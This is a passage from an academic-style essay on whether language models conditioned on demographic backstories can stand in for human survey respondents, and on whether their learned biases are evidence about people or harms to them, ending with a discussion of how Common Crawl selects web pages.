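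If all four hold, and the descriptions match a population, then the model's answers can stand in for that population's answers.

The claim that the model's answers match the real group's needs the most support. Suppose a model gives different answers after "I am a strong Republican" than after "I am a strong Democrat". It may have learned what Republicans write, or what other people write about Republicans. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Position*, a paper that defends simulations of this kind. Mentioning a person's race or gender might steer a model toward a blog post about race or gender rather than text by people of that race or gender. So researchers have to compare the model's answers with the group's, not just check that the answers change with the description.

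Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those within human groups.

### How to build a silicon sample

Argyle and colleagues took responses to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, and used a template to turn each respondent's answers into a short first-person backstory. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican", and goes on to describe a young, upper-class white man.

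To predict votes, the researchers gave GPT-3 a text containing up to ten facts about each respondent, including race, age, party, ideology, church attendance and feelings about the American flag. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They then read off the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the possible next words, rather than having it write a continuation. They added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and "conservative" for Trump, did the same with a similar set of words for his opponent, and ignored everything else. If the first set has a total probability of 0.42 and the second 0.18, Trump's share is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. This is above one half, so the silicon respondent counts as a Trump voter.

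Starting from real respondents also corrects the mix of people. Write V for a Republican vote and B for a backstory. The overall probability of a Republican vote is

P(V) = sum over all backstories of P(V | B) × P(B)

Without a backstory, the model's answer reflects the mix of people in its corpus. If the corpus is 30 percent Republican and 70 percent Democratic, and the model gives Republicans a 0.9 chance of voting Republican and Democrats a 0.1 chance, the overall probability of a Republican vote is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a representative survey finds equal numbers of both, the researcher uses the survey's mix instead and gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

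The correction changes P(B) but not P(V | B), so if real Republicans have only a 0.8 chance of voting Republican, reweighting will not reveal it. The procedure also needs a good survey of real people to supply the mix, so some surveys are still necessary.

### The three studies of GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

- Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the model's texts from human ones.
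- Backward continuity: readers of a text can infer key facts about the person in the description.
- Forward continuity: the text follows naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for its four criteria and asks for repeated support from different data, measures and groups. Pattern correspondence is the most important criterion for inference, since a model could meet the other three by writing believable caricatures.

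In the first study, GPT-3 completed a survey that had asked people for four words to describe supporters of each party. Given the backstory of the young conservative, it listed "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist" for Democrats. The researchers then showed 7,675 lists by people and by GPT-3 to 2,873 raters. The raters thought people had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, where random guessing would give 33 percent. This is some evidence that GPT-3 was not caricaturing partisans, since caricature should have made the party easier to guess. Raters also called 39.8 percent of the human lists extreme, and 41.0 percent of GPT-3's.

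The second study compared predicted votes with the votes that ANES respondents reported. "Independents" here are people who do not lean toward either party.

| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Same vote, everyone | Same vote, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

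GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it contained no reports of the 2020 result. The model still predicted individual votes slightly better for 2020 than for earlier elections, but its estimate of the overall vote share was off by six points, a large error by polling standards.

The agreement figures are less impressive for groups that vote almost entirely one way. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97 percent of Black respondents in 2012, but nearly all of them had voted for Obama. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31 for this group. Among independents, agreement in 2020 was close to a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, because they care less about politics and are more torn between the parties. That is a fair point, but the backstories of independents also reveal the least about their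 vote. When the researchers removed facts from the backstories, they found that party was the most useful single fact. Without party and ideology, the remaining eight facts together still predicted votes better than any one of them alone, so GPT-3 did combine information.

The third study set GPT-3 a harder task. The researchers wrote each respondent's answers as an interview, gave GPT-3 eleven of them and had it supply the twelfth, repeating this for each question. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The human and GPT-3 values differed by 0.026 on average, and GPT-3's associations were weak or strong where people's were. However, each GPT-3 value related a model's answer to a real person's answer, since the researchers had supplied the other eleven. The study therefore shows that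 GPT-3 could fill gaps in real interviews, which is a less demanding test than inventing a respondent from scratch.

### Richer descriptions of individuals

Later researchers have conditioned models on other populations and with more information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and accuracy differed a lot between questions. The paper also cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence.

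The best-known later result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The researchers put each person's transcript into a model's prompt and tested how well the model predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Participants took the survey again two weeks later.

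In the original study, the model gave the participant's answer 68.85 percent of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time, and the often-quoted accuracy of about 85 percent is the ratio of the two. Comparing the model with people's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody should expect a model to predict perfectly answers that people themselves change. But a model can score above 100 percent on this scale. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten will match themselves 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a simulation that always gives the usual answer will match them 90 percent of the time.

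In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of description.

| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Participants' own consistency was 79.5 percent in this analysis. The researchers also compared the simulations with the answers the model gave when it had no information about the person. Given demographics alone, the simulation agreed with those generic answers 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent of the time. Given interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the generic answers 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time.

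These results support conditioning in general but weaken the case for demographic backstories, which appear to leave the model close to its default answers. They are also weaker evidence about learned biases than the accuracy figures suggest. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, the model needs general knowledge to infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, but it learns from the interview that the participant is a student.

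Richer descriptions did not help predict behaviour in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the simulations built by prompting predicted participants' choices better than guessing the sample average for everyone. Three of the researchers also have a financial interest in the method because they co-founded a company that sells simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

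### Preferences that nobody had published

A model that predicts political attitudes may have been trained on published polls that asked the same questions. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this problem by using new questions. They started from 28 short life stories and varied details such as income and age at death to make 21,270 pairs. About 3,000 Americans each read several pairs and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any of the human results, and told it only that it was an adult American.

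GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed about 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's correlation with a random person was 0.33 (about 66 percent agreement) when it answered immediately and 0.36 (about 68 percent) when it reasoned first.

People's answers are noisy. When the same people saw the same pair of lives four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people in effect answer at random 30 percent of the time, and that in an average pair 80 percent truly prefer the more popular life. A model that always picked that life would match a random person's answer 71 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). GPT-5.4 came fairly close, identifying the majority's preference in an estimated 86 to 92 percent of pairs, with a standard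 error of about 12 percentage points.

The model was less reliable as a guide to how people trade one good against another. Relative to income, GPT-5.4 valued a long life about 45 percent more than people did when it answered immediately, and more than twice as much when it reasoned first. Only the second difference was statistically significant. The order of the two stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

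This is perhaps the best evidence that a model can recover attitudes without simply repeating a published survey, but it concerns Americans in general. When Abdel Haq and colleagues added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, the predictions did not meaningfully improve. Adding answers to eight questions about the respondent's attitudes didn't help either. The researchers suggest that many texts in a corpus reveal little about who wrote them, so a model may have had little chance to learn which preferences go with which people. If so, the weakness lies in the second premise, that the model learns separate patterns for separate groups.

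### Five obstacles

Anthis and colleagues accept that results so far are limited, but argue that researchers can overcome five obstacles, which they call diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalization.

One problem is that model answers tend to be more alike than people's. In one game, players choose a number from 11 to 20 and earn extra points for choosing exactly one less than their opponent. People spread their choices widely, with a median of 17, while models almost always chose 19 or 20. Another problem is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, which comes from post-training and may lead a model to play an unrealistically trusting or generous person.

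Anthis and colleagues define bias as systematic inaccuracy in simulating particular groups. This differs from the usual definition, because removing a social stereotype can make a simulation less accurate. Men ran about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2024, so a simulation that assumed equal numbers of male and female chief executives would be wrong. A simulation that made most American pharmacists men would also be wrong, since 60 percent are now women. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of them should reproduce it. Anthis and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report whether each bias makes a simulation more or less accurate.

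Alienness means that a model reaches human-like answers by a process unlike a human's. In studies of personality, for example, models matched broad patterns but did worse on individual questions. Alienness makes the last obstacle, generalization, harder to overcome. If a model gets familiar questions right for reasons unrelated to how people think, researchers have less reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones, where a substitute for human data would be most useful.

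They suggest remedies including using interviews in place of demographic labels, training the model further on social science data, and asking it to forecast people's answers as an expert instead of playing a person. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. They leave complete studies without human participants for later.

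### Using a model's bias to find unwritten rules

A related proposal is to study the bias itself. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* that models learn rules that people follow without stating them, and that researchers should use models to make these rules explicit.

The researchers use peer review as their example. They collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, with reviewers' scores and comments, and paired papers so that one had scored clearly higher than the other. A model read summaries of 50 pairs and proposed five explanations for the differences. The researchers then used a model to check which pairs each explanation fitted, and asked for new explanations of the remaining pairs. After four rounds, 20 explanations covered 97 percent of the pairs they tested.

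Before it saw any papers, the model mostly named conventional virtues such as theoretical rigour. The explanations that best fitted the pairs were more often about storytelling and how a paper connects to other work. Reviewers' comments resembled the model's initial list. How often reviewers mentioned a quality correlated at 0.49 with how often the model had named it beforehand, and at −0.14 with how many pairs that quality explained. Bao and colleagues infer that reviewers reward good storytelling but avoid saying so.

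The inference is plausible, but the 97 percent figure supports it only weakly. If the 20 explanations were independent, each would need to fit only about 16 percent of the pairs for all 20 to cover 97 percent together. Storytelling is also vague enough that a model might attribute more of it to any paper that is better for other reasons. The scores, which came from human reviewers, are the most solid part of the evidence. Bao and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, and the natural next step would be to test whether rewriting a paper's story without changing the science raises its scores.

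They also answer the objection that publishing unwritten rules would help people game the system. They argue that researchers at elite institutions already know many of these rules, so secrecy mostly hurts outsiders.

### Concessions and possible refutations

Argyle and colleagues said that researchers must establish a model's fidelity separately for each topic, and they never claimed that a model could reproduce a particular individual or that every answer would make sense. But they originally expected that, once a model had been shown to be faithful on a topic, researchers could use it to study that topic before collecting human data, or without collecting any.

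Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*. They recommend checking the model in every study that uses one, because success on one task does not carry over even to similar-looking tasks. A model may match a group's average opinion but be wrong about the spread of opinions, the views of a subgroup or the effect of a message. Later studies have found silicon samples that match averages but vary too little. Having to check every new question against human answers removes much of the practical appeal of silicon samples, which then save money only when a small check can support a much larger study.

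The same paper explains why one failure would not refute the view. The task may be beyond all language models, but the failure could also be due to the particular model, its post-training or a poor prompt. These cautions are sensible, though together they could excuse almost any bad result. Argyle and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to register their standard of success in advance.

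By this standard, several findings would count heavily against the view. One is that describing a group to the model brings its answers no closer to the real group's than its default answers are. The life-story study found this for demographic descriptions, but results for European country labels suggest the opposite. Another is that a simple formula, fitted to a few hundred real respondents, predicts a group's answers as well as the conditioned model does. A third is that models do well on questions with published results but badly on new ones, though GPT-5.4 largely passed this test. The most direct refutation would come from asking people for both their own views and their guesses about another group's views. If the model's answers as "Republicans" were closer to Democrats' guesses about Republicans than to Republicans' own answers, conditioning would be reproducing a stereotype of the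 group rather than its attitudes.

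## The view that learned biases are harms and not data

Researchers who use embeddings or silicon samples treat a learned bias as a measurement and ask how accurate it is. Others focus on the people the bias affects. If a model associates disability with violence and misery, these critics see an injury to disabled people that developers should prevent. They also doubt that anyone should consult such a model to learn what disabled people think.

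This view combines three claims that people often conflate: learned biases cause harm when people use the model, they provide no information about any human population, and treating them as evidence is itself harmful, even in careful research. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

### Dominant views in web text

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) dispute the assumption that a large enough corpus must represent everyone. They argue that at every stage of building a corpus, people with dominant views are more likely to have their words included.

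Young people and people in rich countries have better access to the internet. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Harassment also drives some people off large sites. In several cases Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Some older people prefer to write about ageism on blogs, but few other sites link to these, so a program that collects pages by following links is less likely to find them. Developers also filter what they collect. One large corpus excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but the list includes words like "twink", so it also removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for each other.

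Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than among the British and American public. Their evidence is mostly indirect. It shows who uses certain sites and what filters remove, but we can't work out how much of the text is misogynistic from the fact that most Reddit users are young men. Audits of web corpora can measure that more directly.

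If the conclusion is right, the biases are poor evidence about the whole public, but they could still be good evidence about the people who wrote most of the text. The argument depends on this, since a model can only spread dominant views if it has learned them from someone.

As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write about earlier shootings. Bender and colleagues also worry that a model trained before such a change will keep repeating the older account, a problem they call "value-lock".

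### Who is harmed, and how

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, argue that calling a system biased explains little until the researcher states what behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never stated this. Researchers used "racial bias", for example, both for an embedding that places African American names near unpleasant words and for a program that rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The term therefore covered both how texts portray Black people and how systems treat them when they write.

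Blodgett and colleagues sort the harms into two main kinds. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. One example would be a program that screened job applications and ranked people with African American names lower. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favorably than others, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which BERT, an early Google language model, linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. Such associations can demean disabled people even if nobody loses a job because of them.

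A single system can cause two kinds of harm. A program that rates African-American English as offensive reinforces the old prejudice that the dialect is bad English. If a website then deletes tweets because of those ratings, the people who wrote them also lose a place to speak, or have to change how they write to keep it.

The evidence of harm in use was uneven when Blodgett and colleagues wrote. About a fifth of the papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers on embeddings speculated that stereotypes would affect résumé screening but went no further. Blodgett and colleagues think that researchers should stop relying on such hypothetical effects and treat representational harms as bad in themselves. That makes the claim of harm easier to support, because the demeaning output is itself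 the harm, but more dependent on a moral judgement about the output.

They did not argue that learned biases are uninformative. They left out studies that use bias in language technology to measure bias in text or in the world, such as Garg and colleagues' work on a century of books, because these were outside the scope of their survey. Their account of language gives such studies some support. They say people pass on beliefs about each other partly through group labels and stereotypes, and if so, a corpus should contain traces of those beliefs.

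### Replacing people in research

A silicon sample may replace people whom a researcher would otherwise have asked, even though it never screens job applicants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with models, including three commercial products. The promised benefits were faster or larger studies in 14 proposals, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and less harm to participants in six, for instance in experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal.

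In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri dispute the promise that simulated participants will make research samples more diverse. Psychologists have long drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Crockett and Messeri warn that simulations may entrench this problem, because researchers will come to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, a psychologist might test a theory on simulated people from 50 countries, but all 50 samples would come from one model and one corpus. If the corpus contains little writing from 30 of the countries, the model may fill the gaps with what Americans and Europeans write about them. The test would still look like much broader evidence than a test on 200 American students.

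Crockett does not oppose machine learning in research in general. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Crockett describes using it to study public discussion on social media. The people in such a study at least wrote the words the researcher analyses.

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies that the critique is "correct but incomplete". It points out that cross-cultural studies are expensive and that some communities resist the usual ways of recruiting participants. Models could make research with these people easier without replacing them, as long as researchers also validate the results with humans. This seems right for living populations. The proposal is much weaker for historical populations, which the paper also mentions, because nobody can collect new answers from people in 1910 to check a model against.

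Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical problems, which better models might solve, from intrinsic ones that would remain. The practical problems include invented facts, outdated attitudes and poor coverage of minority opinions. Models also cannot supply reaction times or facial expressions, which psychologists often rely on.

The intrinsic problems concern what participants can do besides supply answers. A person can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. When a model takes the person's place, the developers gain some of this power and the rest disappears. A more accurate model would not fix this. If a council simulated a village's response to a planned road and got every answer right, the villagers would still have had no chance to refuse, or to say that the council should have asked about a bus.

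I would not be enough, on this argument, for the council to publish its method.

It would have to let the villagers help set the questions and object to how the model represented them. Agnew and colleagues recommend roughly the same for any project that uses such substitutes.

This objection is strongest when participants have a stake in the result, as in public consultation or product design. It is weaker against research in which the subjects never had any control. A historian who reads old newspapers does not share power with the people who wrote them, but few people think this makes the newspapers bad evidence.

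Agnew and colleagues also question whether researchers can interpret a model's answers at all. They imagine a researcher testing two website designs when an alien appears and knocks the mouse, so that the computer records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher should not add this to the data. With a human participant, the researcher can assume that anyone in the same seat would click for similar reasons, but nobody knows whether the alien has preferences.

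Models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, and Agnew and colleagues allow for careful inferences. For example, models tend to pick the first option in a list, and a researcher might infer that shoppers do too. How far such inferences should go depends on a disagreement described in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025). Some philosophers accept a model whose workings nobody understands if its results are reliable. Others also want to know that it reaches them by a suitable process. The alien should trouble the second group more, because the first could reasonably use its clicks as evidence about people if they had predicted human choices for a hundred nights.

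But the researchers who have to do the checking often have no access to the training data or the model itself, as Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) note in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*. They say that all models are wrong in some way, and that scientists can use one well only if they know how and why it is wrong. Scientists usually don't know this about language models.

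### Misportrayal and flattening

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that training leads conditioned models to misportray groups, by describing them as outsiders would, and to flatten them, by portraying their members as too alike.

Misportrayal comes from how identity appears in text. Blind people who write about immigration seldom mention that they are blind. The phrase "a blind person" is more likely to appear in writing about blind people, much of it by sighted people. So a prompt that names the identity may steer the model toward outsiders' writing. When the researchers asked for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, one answer began with the speaker's regret at not being able to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

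The researchers trace flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. This explanation is less convincing. Suppose that 70 percent of a group's texts express opinion A and 30 percent opinion B, and that the model gives A a probability of q. The standard objective, cross-entropy, gives an average loss of

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

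The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7 and the model gives B its full 30 percent. If q is 0.95, so that B gets only 5 percent, the loss rises to about 0.93. The objective therefore penalizes a model for dropping the minority opinion. Real models may still learn small subgroups badly because their training data contains little text from those groups, but the objective alone does not explain flat answers.

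To test for both problems, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people online, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. In July and August 2023, the researchers told four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to "speak from the perspective of" each identity and collected 100 answers per question. The questions covered topics such as life in America as a member of the group, politics, and whether certain messages were offensive. Nearly all called for answers in the participants' own words.

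This is close to the most direct test of whether conditioning reproduces a group's attitudes or a stereotype of the group. Wang and colleagues applied six similarity measures to each of the four models, for 24 comparisons per question. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers.

| Identity | Life in America (one question) | Politics (two questions) |
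|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models also sounded more like outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. These counts are far higher than chance would produce, although the six measures use the same answers and so are not independent tests. The researchers single out only these five identities across the four models, so the problem was not universal. They found no misportrayal when the task was to judge or rephrase a given message, where people's identities made little difference to their answers.

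The pattern fits the proposed mechanism fairly well. White Americans seldom mention that they are White, so other people may do much of the writing that mentions it, and other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. A further experiment supports the mechanism. Wang and colleagues replaced labels like "Black man" with names like Darnell Pierre, because a name usually reveals more about who wrote a text than a group label does. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of real Black participants, though not all the way, and names helped less for White people. But Anthis and colleagues point out that Americans also associate African American names with lower social status and criminal records, so a name may bring in a different stereotype.

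Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. That figure needs some caution because people placed their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers and may have used the scale differently. Measures based on the answers' wording avoid this problem and show much the same result. For example, when asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

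Turning up the randomness of GPT-4's word choices did not fix this. The text became nonsense before its meaning was as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will have the same limitations as long as developers train them on similar text with similar objectives. This is plausible for misportrayal, but whether it holds for flattening depends on what causes the flattening. They suspect that post-training made the GPT models especially flat. One of the other models was trained on examples without moralizing answers and was still flat, but none of the four was a base model, so the study cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

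The researchers also object to conditioning on identity at all, because it treats race or gender as what makes people differ. When GPT-4 played a Black woman commenting on a friend's post, it opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" Someone who only wants a wide range of answers can instead use random descriptions of people's pets, meals and hobbies, which generally produced at least as much variety as demographic labels.

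### When the model is more prejudiced than people

A later study tested models on stereotypes themselves, a task on which biased models might be expected to do well. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (ICML machine learning conference, 2026), compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups. Each group combined several identities, such as Black, gay and transgender women. The models rated historically marginalized groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups such as White heterosexual men more positively.

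They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If half of the people choose 3 and half choose 4 while the model always chooses 4, the distance is 0.5. The average distance between models and people was roughly 0.48 to 0.64, or 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32 that the researchers took from variation within the human answers.

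The errors were also unequal across subgroups. Arif Khan and colleagues compared how faithfully each model reproduced the human ratings for different subgroups. For disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, the ratio between subgroups fell below four fifths in every model. This threshold resembles a rule of thumb in American employment law, under which a hiring rate for one group below four fifths of another's is a sign of possible discrimination. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports findings from other work that models may be less accurate for disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented on the internet.

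The extra prejudice has two possible explanations. The models may exaggerate what people think, perhaps because hostile writing is more common online than hostile opinions are in the population. Or the raters may have hidden some of their prejudice, and the models may have learned it from people who were writing more freely. Someone who treats text as a record of unspoken attitudes would expect the second explanation. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which is correct, and 193 people are a small sample for a claim about the public.

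The distance also says little about whether the models ranked the 50 groups in the same order as people did.

### Harm, information and permission

A bias can do harm because it is informative, and the amount of harm it does doesn't affect how strong it is as evidence. For example, a hiring program trained on an employer's past decisions may rank applicants with African American names lower. If it does so because the employer did, its rankings are evidence of the employer's prejudice, and a lawyer for the rejected applicants would want to see them.

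The studies of misportrayal and exaggeration are more relevant to whether biases are uninformative, because they show errors, but they show only that models are unreliable about particular things. If a model playing a non-binary person sounds like other people's idea of one, it is poor evidence about non-binary people, but it may be some evidence of how other people see them. Even that evidence may be weak, because the model's answers can be closer to outsiders' answers than to non-binary people's and still be far from both.

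Experimental results are similarly mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used language models to repeat a study in which people judged the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI system's verdict on their credibility. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. The paper concludes that models can show whether an effect exists and which way it runs, but not reliably how large it is or how much it differs between groups. These group differences matter most to critics worried about minorities.

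Messeri made a broader claim to Scientific American, that AI models "represent the views and positions of the people who developed them". Taken literally, this would make the models' answers evidence only about their developers. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's ability to predict the votes of both Republicans and Democrats from short descriptions of the voters. The claim is more plausible as a warning that developers' choices affect every answer.

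Using a bias may be wrong even when the bias is informative. Suppose a model could predict the vote of every resident of a town with 99 percent accuracy. The town would then know who was going to win, but it would have no right to cancel the election. Wang and colleagues cite the warning that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will come to seem like too much effort.

Wang and colleagues also argue that treating models as evidence repeats an old wrong, in which outsiders speak for people who could speak for themselves. For example, researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who do not live as blind people do. This history makes the danger credible, but Wang and colleagues do not describe a case in which simulated answers led to a bad decision, so it is hard to say how large the harm is. It presumably depends on the use. They think models may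 be acceptable for pilot studies, or where questions would distress participants.

Some of the objections also depend more on accuracy than others. If a model represented blind people correctly, the complaint about misportrayal would no longer apply, but Agnew and colleagues could still object that the people concerned have no say.

### Studying bias to expose it

Many researchers measure learned biases because they oppose them. Garg and colleagues used embeddings to document how American books had described women and Asian Americans, and *StereoTales* (2026) presents a way to discover stereotypes in models' open-ended writing in several languages. These researchers can reply that a record of prejudice is useful to the people harmed by that prejudice. If developers delete the associations, the prejudice remains in society and researchers lose one way to document it.

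Bender and colleagues partly agree and call demonstrations of bias "extremely valuable" for revealing possible harms. But they doubt that such tests can find every bias. Some programs that score text for toxicity give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalized group. Researchers also tend to look for the categories that American law protects and may miss prejudices that matter elsewhere. A test can therefore be informative when it finds a stereotype, even if its failure to find one would not be.

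Anthis and colleagues want simulations to reproduce a group's mistaken views of others, but they distinguish between simulating someone who holds a stereotype and simulating someone stereotypically. For example, a simulation of a sighted person may be accurate if it includes the assumption that blind people think about immigration mainly in terms of what they can't see, but a simulation of a blind person who talks that way is inaccurate.

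The critics answer that researchers will confuse the two, and silicon samples make this easy. An embedding gives only a number for how close two words are, which nobody would mistake for testimony, but a model conditioned to answer as a member of a group writes "I" and sounds like a member. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists both "essentializing identities" and "substituting model data for human evidence" among the resulting errors.

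Autism illustrates the harm this confusion could do. According to Wang and colleagues, autistic people have often asked for accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers may press for medical treatment, and the relatives have often been heard instead. If relatives also wrote much of the text that mentions autism, a model prompted to answer as an autistic person might produce requests for treatment. A health service that relied on those answers would then mistake the relatives' views for the patients' views.

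## Whose attitudes web text contains

The question of who wrote the text arises for every group and topic, not only autism, so anyone who interprets a learned bias as an attitude has to say whose attitude it is. Pollsters can answer this because they start from a list of the population and give everyone on it a known chance of selection, but nobody collects web text that way.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

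Most corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages and given the copies away since 2008. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most developers use a web crawl that overlaps with it. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) examined 47 language models and, as cited by Common Crawl, found that 64 percent used a filtered version of the archive.

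The crawling program finds new pages by following links, but there are far too many to follow. According to Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by one of its engineers, an average monthly crawl copied about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. To choose among them, the program gives each domain (stanford.edu, for instance) a budget based on its harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach it from the rest of the web:

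H(x) = sum over all other domains y of 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links from y to x. A newspaper with direct links from 1,000 domains and another 10,000 domains two links away scores 1,000 + 10,000/2 = 6,000, ignoring domains farther away. A support group's website with direct links from 2 domains and another 40 two links away scores 22. In 2022, a top-ranked domain could contribute up to 35 million addresses and one at the bottom up to 1,000. A domain's budget therefore depends on how other websites link to it, which may have little to do with how many people share the views published there.

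English pages made up 46.6 percent of the crawl in 2022. Nagel thinks English may be overrepresented, partly because the crawler's requests list American English as the preferred language. The crawler also runs from Virginia, so some sites send it their English version, and nearby servers respond faster.

Site owners can also block the crawler, which obeys a file called robots.txt that lists what it may copy. As a result, much of social media is missing. The German newspaper *Die Zeit*, one of Nagel's examples, keeps crawlers out of its comment threads by default. According to Mozilla, Facebook and the *New York Times* block most or all of their pages. The crawl thus misses many of the places where people who don't run websites give their opinions.

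Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how much of the web it covers. One reply was 0 percent "to quite a few decimal places". Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, called the archive "by no means comprehensive". Websites now generate so many pages on request that the web has no fixed size, so even in principle there is no complete list of pages comparable to a pollster's list of the population.

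### The audit of C4

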